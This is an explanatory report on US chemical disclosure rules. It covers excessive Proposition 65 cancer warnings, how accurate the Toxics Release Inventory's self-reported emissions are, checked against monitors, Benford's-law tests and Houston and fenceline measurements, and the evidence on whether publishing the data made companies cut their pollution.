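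Vermont Soap, a small maker of natural products, chose to warn customers. In 2015 California listed beta-myrcene, a compound found in lemongrass and hops, after rats fed large amounts of it developed kidney tumours. The company's founder doubted that a soap people rinse off posed any danger, but told the newspaper, "We can't test everything". The founder preferred the warning to the risk of a lawsuit, even after one customer saw it and demanded a refund for $7,000 worth of goods.

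### How common over-warning is

Nobody knows what share of Proposition 65 warnings are unnecessary, because no public agency counts the warnings or checks the products behind them. The most direct evidence comes from letters that OEHHA, the state office in charge of the list, sent to 40 businesses between January 2019 and March 2023, asking which exposures their warnings referred to. According to OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023), most of the businesses did not identify an exposure that was likely to need a warning. However, the sample was small, OEHHA chose it, and the businesses that did not answer may still have had products that needed warnings.

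Businesses' own statements support the finding. OEHHA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024) notes that several companies and trade associations admitted to posting warnings as a precaution against lawsuits, whether or not they knew of a significant exposure. *Proposed Change to Prop. 65 Warning Rules Will Increase Business Costs*, published by CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, also says that there are too many warnings and that consumers treat them as "white noise". Businesses have an interest in making the law look absurd, but they were also admitting that their own labels told customers very little.

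Most companies that use blanket warnings do so deliberately because it is the legally safe option, but some do so by mistake. One consumer told California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) that a pet-bed company had said nothing in its product could cause cancer but it had to put the warning on everything. Proposition 65 does not require this. OEHHA considers blanket warnings contrary to the law's purpose, but enforcers sue over missing warnings, not unnecessary ones.

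### Adding the name of a chemical

The state had unintentionally made blanket warnings easier. New rules that took effect in 2018 required the standard warning to name at least one chemical. Businesses objected that this would not fit on small packages, so OEHHA also allowed a short form that could read "WARNING: Cancer", followed by a web address. OEHHA expected to see the short form on relatively few products, but businesses used it even on washing machines, refrigerators and stoves.

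These labels gave shoppers little useful information. OEHHA found that 245 of the 310 consumer inquiries it received in April 2023 concerned a particular product. Of these, 84 were clearly about the short form, and another 122 might have been. People often asked which chemical the warning referred to, and the office usually didn't know either.

OEHHA first tried to change the rule in January 2021, when it also proposed to limit the short form to small labels. Businesses called the size limit unworkable, and the office missed its deadline and let the proposal lapse in 2022. It tried again in 2023 without the size limit. Since January 2025, new short-form warnings have had to name at least one chemical for each type of harm, such as "Can expose you to formaldehyde, a carcinogen". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that companies already using the old form may keep it until January 2028.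 Shops may sell products labelled before then until stocks run out.

OEHHA hopes that companies required to name a chemical in their warnings will check for one, and will drop the warning if they find none. But several trade associations told OEHHA that many businesses would skip testing and name the most likely chemical, such as lead in food made from plants. OEHHA accepts this if the company has a reasonable basis for its choice, such as a supplier's list of ingredients, because the law has never required testing. An informed guess is more useful than no name, because shoppers can look up the chemical and laboratories can test for it, but it doesn't tell anyone how much of the chemical reaches the person using the product.

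## Reported toxic releases checked against independent measurements

Unlike a Proposition 65 warning, a TRI report gives an amount in pounds, but companies usually estimate that amount instead of measuring it, because the law allows estimates. Scientists, officials and journalists who compared company estimates with air measurements have mostly found more pollution than the estimates implied. But some of the most alarming figures in the TRI were far too high.

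### How a plant arrives at its figure

Plants that don't measure their releases usually estimate them with an emission factor, an average release for each valve, tank or tonne of output. With a factor of 0.001 pounds an hour per valve, a plant with 1,000 valves would report one pound an hour, or 8,760 pounds a year. If ten of the valves are damaged and each leaks half a pound an hour all year, the plant releases about 52,000 pounds, six times as much, but its report stays the same.

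EPA began compiling emission factors decades ago to follow large-scale trends. ProPublica's 2025 investigation, *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels*, explains that many of them are based on few measurements and assume a steady rate of leakage where the real rate varies a lot. By 1999 EPA had rated three-quarters of its factors for accuracy. It considered 29% of all factors average or better and 46% below average or poor, according to *Who's Counting?* (2004), a report by the campaign groups Environmental Integrity Project and Galveston-Houston Association for Smog Prevention. The report also cites a 2001 finding by Congress's auditors that only 4% of the emission figures they reviewed came from direct monitoring or testing, while the rest came from emission factors.

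The Ohio plant that subtracted its norvane waste from its purchases used a mass balance. This method works well for a degreaser, most of which evaporates, but badly for a chemical that mostly ends up in the product. A plant that buys 1 million pounds and ships 990,000 pounds in its products would report a release of 10,000 pounds. If it knows the amount in its products only to within 1%, or 9,900 pounds, the true release could be from 100 to 19,900 pounds.

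Engineers can also calculate a release from the properties of the chemical and the equipment. If a plant sends 100,000 pounds of gas to a flare and assumes the flame destroys 98% of it, it reports 2,000 pounds. If the flame actually destroys only 90%, 10,000 pounds escape.

Even direct measurement rarely covers everything. A smokestack test lasting several hours misses leaks elsewhere on the site and releases during breakdowns on other days. According to the Environmental Integrity Project, twenty Texas plants notified a state agency of 19,200 tons of pollutants from breakdowns, maintenance, start-ups and shutdowns in 2003. Their annual reports to the same agency for that year declared only 3,430 tons in total, leaving out releases they had already disclosed to it. Those reports were for a state inventory and mostly concerned pollutants that are not on the TRI list, such as sulphur dioxide.

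### EPA's air monitors

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared TRI reports with readings from EPA's monitoring network. Plants had reported a 48% fall in releases during the 1990s, and if the fall was real, nearby monitors should have recorded cleaner air. According to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023), the study compared readings from more than 5,000 monitoring stations with the reported air releases of 12 chemicals from plants within 50 kilometres of them. Large drops in reported releases did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations.

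Some mismatch would appear even if every report were accurate, because a monitor also picks up pollution from cars, small businesses and plants outside the register. For example, a monitor might read 10 units of toluene, 4 from reporting plants and 6 from traffic and paint shops. If the plants halve their releases, they correctly report a 50% cut, but the reading falls by only 20%, to 8. Part of the reported decline also came from plants that dropped below a reporting threshold. The comparison is good evidence that TRI totals exaggerate how much cleaner the air became, but it can't identify which plants got their figures wrong.

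### The first-digit test

De Marchi and Hamilton also looked for signs of invented or careless numbers in the reports themselves. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share that begins with the digit *d*:

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

By this formula, 30.1% of the figures should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, 7.9% with 5 and 4.6% with 9. Growth is one process that produces this pattern. If a plant's releases start at 100 pounds and rise by 10% a year, the figure begins with 1 for just over seven years, until it reaches 200. It later begins with 9 for about one year, as it rises from 900 to 1,000.

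People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce the expected pattern of first digits. Among 1,000 reports, about 79 should begin with 5. If 150 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and some managers may have reported round guesses such as 50 or 500.

De Marchi and Hamilton used the monitors to decide which chemicals' reported releases to test against Benford's law. If low first digits were more common than high ones in a chemical's measured concentrations, they expected its reported releases to follow the law. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of their air emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

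An odd pattern of digits does not prove that anyone lied. Honest people round their estimates, and plants that apply the same emission factor to similar equipment get similar answers. For small releases of most chemicals, a plant may report a range instead of a number. If a database replaces "11 to 499 pounds" with a midpoint of about 250, too many figures will begin with 2.

In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied the same digit law to lead reports and found that they fit it better after EPA cut the reporting threshold to 100 pounds in 2001. They found this counterintuitive, and attributed it to companies investing in better reporting to comply with the new rule and to growing public awareness of the dangers of lead. But the rule also stopped most plants from reporting lead as a range, which could have made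 the digits fit the law better even if no one measured more carefully.

Passing a Benford's law test does not prove that reports are accurate, either. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined total releases from 7,684 facilities in areas with declared flood disasters and found that they closely followed the law. This result does not establish the study's conclusion that the register contains no widespread errors or manipulation. If every plant reported a quarter of its true releases, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by the same factor preserves the pattern. An emission factor that is too low for a whole industry causes a similar error.

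### The air over Houston

Texas officials did find an error of this kind. They measured hydrocarbons in the air around Houston that contribute to smog, compared the amounts with what industry had reported, and worked out how much to adjust the reports. The campaign groups behind *Who's Counting?* then applied the Texas adjustments to the whole country's TRI data for 2001. They covered ten chemicals and adjusted only the releases from refineries and chemical plants. These are some of their results:

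| Chemical | Reported (million pounds) | Adjusted (million pounds) | Adjusted ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propylene | 13.9 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Butadiene | 2.1 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Ethylene | 23.9 | 123.6 | 5.2 |
| Benzene | 5.9 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| Toluene | 71.5 | 117.5 | 1.6 |
| Styrene | 46.5 | 57.9 | 1.2 |
| All ten | 272.1 | 605.9 | 2.2 |

The groups announced that releases of carcinogens "such as benzene and butadiene" were four to five times the reported amount, and journalists have repeated the claim. In the groups' own figures, the ratio is slightly above that range for butadiene, below it for benzene, and 2.2 for all ten chemicals together. The ratios for toluene and styrene may be low partly because the groups did not adjust other industries' reports.

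The Texas measurements are strong evidence that Houston's petrochemical plants released much more of some chemicals than they reported. The national figures are much less certain, because they assume that a refinery in Illinois underestimates its releases by the same factor as one in Houston.

### Monitors at the fence

A fenceline monitor, an instrument at a plant's boundary, gives a better idea of what the plant emits than one 50 kilometres away. In 2023 the EPA required 20 facilities to install fenceline monitors temporarily: 11 chemical plants, five coke plants (which bake coal for steelmaking) and four iron and steel mills. The agency also used a computer model of how wind spreads pollution to predict concentrations at the fence from the companies' own emission estimates.

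In 36 of the 37 comparisons ProPublica compiled, the measured level was higher than the predicted level. At U.S. Steel's coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, benzene was 37 times the predicted level. At a Dow plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, vinyl chloride was 156 times the predicted level and ethylene dichloride 1,033 times.

Dow did not necessarily emit 1,033 times as much ethylene dichloride as it had estimated. The wind model may have been wrong, and some of the pollution may have come from other chemical plants clustered in Plaquemine. Six months of measurements may also not represent a typical year. But random errors would have put the measurements below the prediction about as often as above it, and 36 out of 37 were above it, far too many for random error to explain. Either the companies' estimates were too low or the model systematically predicted too little pollution. EPA acknowledged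 the discrepancy and said it had not determined the cause. Cary Secrest, who inspected plants for the agency for 20 years, told ProPublica that companies probably weren't underestimating on purpose, and that nobody can estimate leaks from thousands of pipes and valves without measuring them.

ProPublica compared fenceline air concentrations with a model, not with TRI entries, so its results test the TRI only indirectly. The Tonawanda Coke plant near Buffalo, New York, allows a direct comparison. It reported 6,754 pounds of benzene to the TRI in 2009. EPA inspectors that year found 91 tons of benzene a year escaping, or 27 times as much, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory doesn't offer full picture of pollution*. Residents had already found dangerous levels in 2004 in air samples they collected with buckets and hand-held vacuums. The plant was one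 of the worst cases, since EPA had reason to raid it, so the 27-fold gap can't be applied to other plants.

An Obama-era rule has required refineries to measure benzene at their fence lines and to act when it exceeds a set level. At one refinery in New Mexico, the yearly average was more than 100 times the level EPA had modeled. It fell sharply over four years, and by 2022 the refinery met the standard. The monitors helped the company find leaks that its estimates had missed.

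In 2024 EPA adopted rules that would have put permanent monitors at more than 130 other plants. As of December 2026, most of the monitoring has not begun. Chemical plants were due to start in July 2026, but the Trump administration pulled back the requirement two days before it took effect, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Communities Face Broken Promises on Air Pollution Monitoring* (2026). The start date for coke plants is now 5 July 2027, according to *EPA Grants Coke Plants Breathing Room on Emissions Requirements*, from the law firm Goldberg Segalla. President Trump has also exempted scores of facilities from the chemical-plant rule, which EPA is rewriting, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *A Hard-Won Rule to Cut Chemical Plant Pollution Is Being Unraveled* (2026).

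EPA has cut back monitoring in other rules too. Earthjustice, which had sued for stricter standards for makers of polyether polyols, says in its statement *EPA Yields to Industry in Air Pollution Rule for Chemical Manufacturing Plants* that EPA's new standards dropped a proposal for monitors at plant boundaries. In March 2026, EPA proposed to end a requirement for continuous monitoring at larger plants that sterilise products with ethylene oxide, a potent carcinogen, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

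Indorama's plant in Port Neches, Texas, one of those exempted, was among the 20 that had to install monitors in 2023. Its readings indicated ethylene oxide at seven times the level the new rule would have allowed. In August 2026, air-monitoring experts measured the air near the plant for five days and found carcinogens well above the levels the federal government considers safe, according to SEJ's *Trump Waived Pollution Rules at a Texas Plant. It's Spewing Carcinogens* (2026). Five days are too few to establish a yearly average, but without a permanent monitor, residents depend on short studies like this one and on the company's own estimates.

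### Plants that never reported

Some plants did not even send EPA an estimate. In *Toxic Chemicals* (1991), GAO found that at least 10,000 facilities had not submitted required reports. For comparison, about 23,000 facilities reported in 1999, after the government had extended the requirement to more industries. GAO found that many small and medium-sized companies didn't know they had to report. Those that did know had little to fear. GAO auditors told Congress in *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program* that EPA had penalised few of the missing facilities, partly because of a backlog of cases.

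The missing reports probably distorted the national totals less than their number suggests. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder 2008) reviews an enforcement campaign in Minnesota that found many non-reporters. Most were small polluters, so adding them barely changed the state's total, though their missing reports still matter to people who live nearby.

EPA's inspectors spent most of their effort finding plants that hadn't reported and had little time to check whether the reports they had were right. The agency fined 683 facilities for failing to report in the register's first five years.

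GAO's estimate is 35 years old, and a more recent figure that looks much better probably measures something different. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) found the data for the yearly summary 99% complete, and credited EPA's efforts to collect late reports before it froze the data. A count of late reports is unlikely to include plants that have never reported.

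### Releases that never happened

In 2016 a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds into the air, up from 164 pounds the year before. It reported 5,556 pounds in 2017 and about the same amount in each of the next two years. EPA assumed that a fifth of the chromium was hexavalent, a form that causes lung cancer. By that calculation, the factory, which had several schools downwind, was one of the most dangerous air polluters in the country.

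ProPublica noticed an increase in Boeing's reported chromium releases while mapping cancer risk from industrial air pollution, and sent a reporter to investigate. None of the 39 people the reporter interviewed, including workers at the factory, had heard of an increase. Boeing had told Oregon's regulators that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016, and had calculations and smokestack tests to support that figure. In its reports to the federal register, it had started counting the chromium materials it bought as releases, although most of the chromium stayed on the aircraft parts or in the filters. Boeing admitted the error and said it would correct the reports.

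ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said their reports contained errors. Some had typed a number in the wrong place, and others had confused purchases with releases, as Boeing had. Several said they released no hexavalent chromium but could not report this, because the TRI form combines it with a far less dangerous type of chromium.

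The 29% is not an error rate for the whole register, because a plant that accidentally overstates its releases tenfold is likely to end up among the 200 worst, while one that understates them tenfold goes unnoticed. Companies are also more willing to correct a figure that makes them look bad. ProPublica acknowledged that some may have lowered an estimate mainly to avoid bad publicity.

Companies also over-report because they misunderstand the rules. NACWA, an association of sewage agencies, found that companies often reported acids, including nitric acid, as released to sewers when they had used them to neutralise waste water, for which the correct entry is zero. De Marchi and Hamilton tested air releases rather than sewer releases, but these errors make confusion a more plausible explanation for the odd nitric acid figures there too.

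### What EPA's checks can catch

Besides calling facilities about unusual figures each year, EPA uses reporting software that warns companies about possible mistakes as they fill in the form, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*, a page last updated in January 2026. Staff also contact plants that have stopped reporting. These checks suit some errors much better than others:

| Error | How likely EPA is to notice |
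|---|---|
| A misplaced decimal point | Likely, if it causes a large change from the year before |
| Last year's number copied into this year's form | Likely, because staff look for identical quantities |
| No air release for a volatile chemical stored in bulk | Likely, because staff look for this combination |
| An emission factor that is too low every year | Unlikely, because the figures are steady and look normal |
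| A plant that has never reported | Only if it turns up in another programme's records or an inspection |

Errors can also go uncorrected after EPA questions a figure. EPA asked Boeing about its chromium figures, but the factory said they were accurate and the agency apparently did not pursue it further. ProPublica's reporter found the error using records from Oregon's regulators, who require companies to submit the calculations behind their figures and then check them. EPA would find it hard to prove an estimate wrong when neither it nor the company has measured the releases, and it rarely tries. Long and colleagues report that TRI reports featured in fewer than 2% of the environmental compliance cases de Marchi and Hamilton examined, and those cases often concerned plants that had filed nothing.

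Errors can also enter the published data after companies have reported. In 2019, EPA's inspector general warned that people looking up releases from public sewage works would not always get accurate or consistent figures (infoDOCKET, *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert*, 2019).

### Using the figures anyway

Despite these errors, the reports contain real information about pollution. Currie and Schmieder matched the reports to birth records from large American counties and found that babies did worse in years when local plants reported higher releases. The effect was larger for chemicals known to harm development than for others, and larger for leaks near the ground than for gases from tall smokestacks, which drift further away. This pattern would be very unlikely if the reports were mostly noise.

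Large reported changes at a single plant also usually have a physical cause. Currie and Schmieder cite an audit by Natan and Miller (1998) of plants that had reported large changes. It found that changes in operations and production explained more than 90% of the reductions, though this does not show that disclosure caused those changes. Small changes are harder to interpret because a plant can report one just by switching to a different emission factor. The Boeing case is a reason to call the plant before believing a very large increase.

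The reports are also reasonably good for ranking plants of the same kind, since a shared error partly cancels out. If two refineries report 10,000 and 40,000 pounds and both use factors that are four times too low, the second is still the larger polluter. Comparing industries is riskier. A boat builder that correctly reports 60,000 pounds would look worse than both refineries, although the second actually releases 160,000. *Who's Counting?* adjusted the figures for just ten chemicals, and Texas moved from third to first among the states for toxic air releases and Louisiana from ninth to second.

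Reported releases can rank even similar plants in the wrong order if one is badly maintained. Two refineries that have the same number of valves and use the same emission factor will report the same leaks, even if one replaces its seals every year and the other waits until they fail. A neighbour would need a monitor at the fence to find out which is safer to live beside.

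## What the Toxics Release Inventory changed in company behaviour

Releases reported to the TRI have fallen steeply, though companies may under-report them. EPA (2009) calculated that releases fell by 61%, or 1.83 billion pounds, between 1988 and 2007 for the chemicals and industries that the register covered consistently over that period. According to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025), releases fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023.

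EPA has long credited the TRI itself. In a paper for EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Kraft, Abel and Stephan quote the agency calling it a "tremendously successful program" whose results "speak loudly for themselves". Many legal scholars agreed. The law review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* describes how the TRI's apparent success led many to call disclosure the third wave of environmental law.

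The decline alone does not show that publicity caused it. Bui points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005) that researchers cannot directly test how plants responded to the register's introduction, because nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before it. Manufacturers across the country also started reporting in the same year, which left no group of similar, non-reporting plants for comparison.

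The size of the decline depends on the starting year. In the national totals used in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003), releases fell by 80% from 1987 to 1992 but by only 42% from 1988 to 1992, because the totals drop by almost two-thirds in the first year. EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* puts that first-year drop at about 9%, presumably because the agency left out substances it had since removed from the list.

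### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Companies were also preparing for stricter laws. When EPA published the 1988 figures, its head, William Reilly, urged Congress to pass a new Clean Air Act that would require cuts of 74 to 90% in toxic air emissions. Congress passed one in 1990. A chemical company that cut its emissions in 1991 may have been reacting to bad press or preparing for the new rules. Massachusetts passed its own toxic chemicals law in 1989. The state also lost almost a third of its manufacturing jobs between 1988 and 1992, according to Bui and Mayer, which would have reduced releases even if no plant had changed its methods.

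The other obstacle is that most of these studies measure success by the companies' own figures, which may be inaccurate. Bad publicity gives managers a reason to pollute less, but also to look for a lower estimate. If a plant reports 500,000 pounds, appears in the local newspaper and then hires an engineer whose new method gives 350,000 pounds, a researcher will see a 30% cut even if the plant releases as much as before. Plants that drop below a reporting threshold also add to the apparent decline.

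Bui and Mayer suggest that some companies overestimated their releases at first because they did not yet know how to calculate them or feared having to admit to a higher figure later. Early overestimates can't be the whole explanation, since reported releases rose in more than a third of the Massachusetts ZIP codes (postal districts) that had any.

### Share prices

EPA first published the inventory's figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined how the share prices of the listed companies changed on the day of publication. It measured each share's abnormal return, which is the change in its price beyond what the movement of the whole market would predict. If a share falls by 1% on a day when the market's movement would predict a fall of 0.6%, its abnormal return is −0.4%.

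Hamilton found that the companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. This is a modest loss, about 0.2% for a company worth $2 billion, which is less than many share prices move on an ordinary day. But it may well have exceeded the cost of some repairs, such as fixing leaking valves. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when their releases were first published later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is the best evidence that investors made companies clean up, because it connects the market's reaction to a later change in behaviour. But a company that overestimated its releases in the first report would also have seen its share price fall, and would then have reported a large cut when it corrected the mistake.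 Companies with surprisingly high releases probably also attracted more attention from regulators and had more cheap ways to reduce their emissions.

Khanna and colleagues (1998), whose work Bui reviews, studied chemical companies over several years and concluded that a single announcement might not affect investors, but that repeated ones let them judge whether a company was improving. Companies released less on site after investors reacted badly. They sent more waste elsewhere whether investors had reacted well or badly. Another firm may treat that waste properly, or it may only end up in a different town's landfill.

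Bui found a statistical problem in this literature. Studies of this kind usually assume that each company's abnormal return is independent of the others. But all the companies' figures came out on the same day, so any other news that affected manufacturers that day would have moved many of their shares together. If *n* companies have abnormal returns with a standard deviation of *σ* and an average correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of their average return is

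*SE* = *σ*√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*)

In a hypothetical sample of 400 companies, abnormal returns average −0.25%, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the returns are independent, the standard error is 0.1%. The average fall is 2.5 times that, which most researchers would accept as a real effect. But if the companies' returns have a correlation of only 0.02, the standard error triples to 0.3%, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

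After correcting for this for petroleum companies, Bui found no significant reaction to the announcements. Oil companies that had to report did about as well as those that did not. Investors may have reacted in other industries, however. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that market reactions differed between them. Bui's finding does mean that the original results are less certain than they look.

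### House prices

If neighbours cared about the new figures, houses near the worst plants should have lost value when the figures came out and gained value when a plant cleaned up. Bui and Mayer tested this in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes, using price indexes that track repeated sales of the same houses. Houses near polluting plants were cheaper, but these districts were poorer and more industrial to begin with, so Bui and Mayer compared changes in prices with changes in releases and found no connection.

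House prices showed no significant response to the inventory's first figures or to later reductions in total releases. The estimates ruled out, with 95% confidence, that a large drop in releases raised house prices by more than 0.5%, or $750 on a $150,000 house. In one version of the analysis, a drop of about 18,000 pounds in carcinogen releases was associated with a 0.2% rise in prices, but among so many tests, one or two such results could be due to chance.

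Bui and Mayer found no sign that house prices moved before the announcements, as they should have if residents already knew which plants were dirty or expected them to improve. Prices also reacted no more in places where many people read newspapers. But ZIP codes are large, so a few streets beside a plant could lose value without much effect on the average. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari studied individual houses around Philadelphia and found that prices closest to the plants may even have risen slightly after the first announcement, perhaps because neighbours had expected worse.

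A later change in the law provided a second test. In 1998 EPA extended the register to several more heavily polluting industries, and their figures became public in 2000. The plants were already operating, so only the information was new. In a working paper, the economist Sanders found that this time households revised their beliefs about local pollution, and Moulton, Sanders and Wentland have since studied the same change. The difference from Massachusetts may come from the industries involved, or from people being able to look up a plant on the internet by 2000.

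House prices show whether buyers value the information, but they are only indirect evidence of what companies do with it. Bui and Mayer also tested whether local pressure drove the cuts in releases. If it had, releases should have fallen most in places with many registered voters, newspaper readers or college graduates, where people can organise more easily. None of these characteristics made a detectable difference, and releases fell most where they had been highest to begin with.

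### Refineries and state programmes

Bui's study of oil refineries is the most careful attempt to separate the effects of disclosure from those of other regulation. It combines data on the refineries' toxic releases with confidential census data on their output and spending, and with data on their emissions of air pollutants that the government had long regulated, such as sulphur dioxide and soot.

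The refineries became much cleaner after 1987, and neither lower output nor a switch to unlisted chemicals explains the improvement. Toxic releases fell as refineries spent more on controlling ordinary pollution, and the releases also depended on how strict the local rules for ordinary pollutants were. This is partly because a refinery that seals its tanks to keep in smog-forming vapours also keeps in the benzene they contain. Bui concludes that much of the fall in toxic releases was a by-product of conventional regulation, though disclosure may have contributed.

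Refineries in states with additional rules on toxics, such as a statewide target for reducing them, also released significantly less per unit of output. Refining is heavily regulated and has few alternatives to crude oil, so these results may not hold for furniture makers or printers, which can more easily change their solvents.

Kraft, Abel and Stephan compared all 50 states, counting how many of 11,353 facilities had increased or reduced their releases between 1991 and 1997. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had a higher ratio of reducers to increasers, and membership mattered more than any other factor they tested. This fits the idea that disclosure is more effective where citizens are organised. However, the comparison has only 50 data points, and states with strong conservation groups also tend to have stricter regulators. The same factors explained little about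 how much waste plants generated before treatment and recycling.

### Newer studies

Recent research has better comparison groups, though much of it concerns other kinds of disclosure. Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied state freedom-of-information laws, which let people request records from state environmental agencies. Facilities' toxic emissions fell after states introduced or strengthened these laws. They also compared pairs of facilities on opposite sides of a state border, which largely rules out federal regulation as the explanation because both facilities face the same federal rules and similar markets. Some of the fall could still reflect companies revising their emissions estimates under closer scrutiny.

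The effect was concentrated in states with lenient environmental policies and more public corruption. This fits poorly with the view that disclosure works mainly by helping strict regulators. Outsiders may benefit more from the information in states where officials do less with it.

Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, examined a federal programme that makes thousands of industrial facilities measure and report their greenhouse gases. Facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the government published the data. If the TRI had an effect of that size, publicity would explain about an eighth of the 61% fall. This comparison is rough because plants can capture many toxic releases, such as leaks and solvent vapours, whereas carbon dioxide is often an unavoidable product of burning fuel.

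The same programme seems to have had a serious side effect. It covers power plants that emit more than 25,000 tons a year, and some companies own plants both above and below that limit. Muller, in the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024), reports that these companies lowered emission rates at the plants that had to disclose, while rates at their smaller plants rose by 25 to 60%. The public figures would therefore exaggerate the improvement. Nobody can easily check whether the TRI's thresholds had the same effect, because plants below them file no reports.

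### Pounds and poison

A fall in pounds released improves health only if the chemicals that fell were dangerous and reached people. If a plant stops releasing 10,000 pounds of a solvent with a toxicity weight of 10 and starts releasing 1,000 pounds of another with a weight of 1,000, its releases fall by 90% in pounds, but its toxicity-weighted releases rise tenfold.

EPA's figures for 2001 to 2007, with and without such weights, show how much the choice of measure matters.

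| Measure | Change, 2001 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| Facilities reporting | −15% |
| Pounds released | −27% |
| Pounds released, without metal mining | −12% |
| Pounds per facility, without metal mining | +4% |
| Pounds weighted by toxicity | −52% |

In these years the toxicity-weighted total fell faster than the unweighted total, but much of its fall may come from mines that reported less arsenic, possibly because of a court case about how they had to count it. The weights also don't account for whether a chemical reaches anyone. Asbestos made up 31% of the weighted total for 2007, and almost all of it went into landfills.

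EPA also found that combined releases rose at the plants that had reported less than 100,000 pounds in 2001. These plants made up more than 85% of the total. Part of the rise is a statistical artefact, since a plant whose releases happened to be unusually low in 2001 was likely to report more later. Still, someone living near one of these plants can't assume that its releases followed the national trend.

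Companies may also concentrate on the cuts that look best. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large firms reduced their total emissions but, compared with smaller firms, made no significant cut in the most harmful ones. Privately owned firms reduced the most harmful emissions more aggressively than others, even though they have no share price to protect, which suggests that investor pressure was not the main reason for the cuts.

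The recent decline is even weaker evidence of the effect of publicity. EPA reports that air releases fell by 245 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, and electric utilities account for 138 million of that. Only power stations that burn coal or oil have to report, so when a utility replaces a coal plant with a gas one, the new plant's releases don't appear in the inventory. EPA's *Trends in Releases* (2024) attributes most of the decline in land releases to metal mines.

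### How large the effect could be

One argument that disclosure had a large effect is that most of the reduction came in the register's first five years, when EPA had barely begun to write the detailed rules that the 1990 Clean Air Act required. Bui and Mayer call the older federal standards for toxic air pollutants "completely unsuccessful". Many of the cuts also seem to have been real. Currie and Schmieder estimate that the fall in toluene releases alone prevented about 220 infant deaths in 2000.

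They can also argue that studies like Bui's understate the effect of disclosure by treating regulation as a rival explanation. GAO found in 1991 that federal and state agencies and campaign groups had used the data extensively to get new laws passed. If publicity led to a law that cut releases, a study that subtracts the law's effect also subtracts some of the effect of publicity.

The case for a small effect relies on the same early years, when companies were learning to estimate their releases, factories were closing and everyone expected stricter rules. When researchers account for some of these factors, as in the refinery study, less of the decline can be attributed to disclosure. The better-controlled studies of other disclosure laws find effects, but the only one with a clear estimate for total emissions found an effect of less than 10%. On this evidence, disclosure probably caused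 some reductions, but less than half of the 61% decline, unless we also count reductions caused by the laws it helped bring about.

### Who put pressure on companies

The best-supported explanation is that regulators used the data and companies expected them to. EPA used the first reports to negotiate 80% cuts in toxic air emissions at the 40 worst plants. It then worked with industry on 17 especially worrying chemicals, and companies volunteered to cut their releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Bui thinks the register most likely led refineries to clean up through state and local governments' use of the data. Tomar found that worry about future legislation also seemed to motivate the cuts in greenhouse gases.

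Managers probably learned something from the figures too. GAO found that publication prompted some companies to set their own reduction goals. In Tomar's study, measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to make no difference. Facilities cut emissions once they could compare themselves with their competitors, which was possible only because the competitors also had to publish. This doesn't fit the popular account that executives were shocked into action by seeing their own plants' totals for the first time.

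The evidence that investors influenced company behaviour depends heavily on a few days of share prices and on a method that Bui has shown to be unreliable. Investors may have influenced some companies, especially those with surprisingly bad figures.

Ordinary neighbours seem to have had the least direct influence. EPA, the states and manufacturers told GAO that they received few requests for data from individual citizens. More than half of the residents GAO polled in three heavily polluted counties wanted to know more about local pollution but did not know that the data existed. Yet in a survey that Kraft and colleagues cite, over half of corporate leaders said that pressure from community activists had affected their companies. Both findings can be true if a few activists and journalists read the data for everyone else. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012), a study of 25,523 plants, found that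 those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their toxic emissions.

These intermediaries also need help, because the raw data are hard to interpret. Some state governments only passed on the figures for local plants, while others turned them into reports and analyses, according to Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp in *Information Disclosure Policy*. EPA has published estimates of cancer risk from air pollution, which communities have used for decades to hold polluters to account. In 2026 those estimates went missing, according to Mulkey in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (2026).

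## Blood and urine tests and company interviews on Proposition 65

The federal government has tested Americans' blood and urine for industrial chemicals since 1999, so researchers who study Proposition 65 don't have to rely on companies' own figures, as most studies of the TRI do. This testing, called biomonitoring, measures a chemical, or what the body turns it into, in the people the law is supposed to protect. It can't show why a level changed, so researchers have also asked companies what they did when California listed a chemical.

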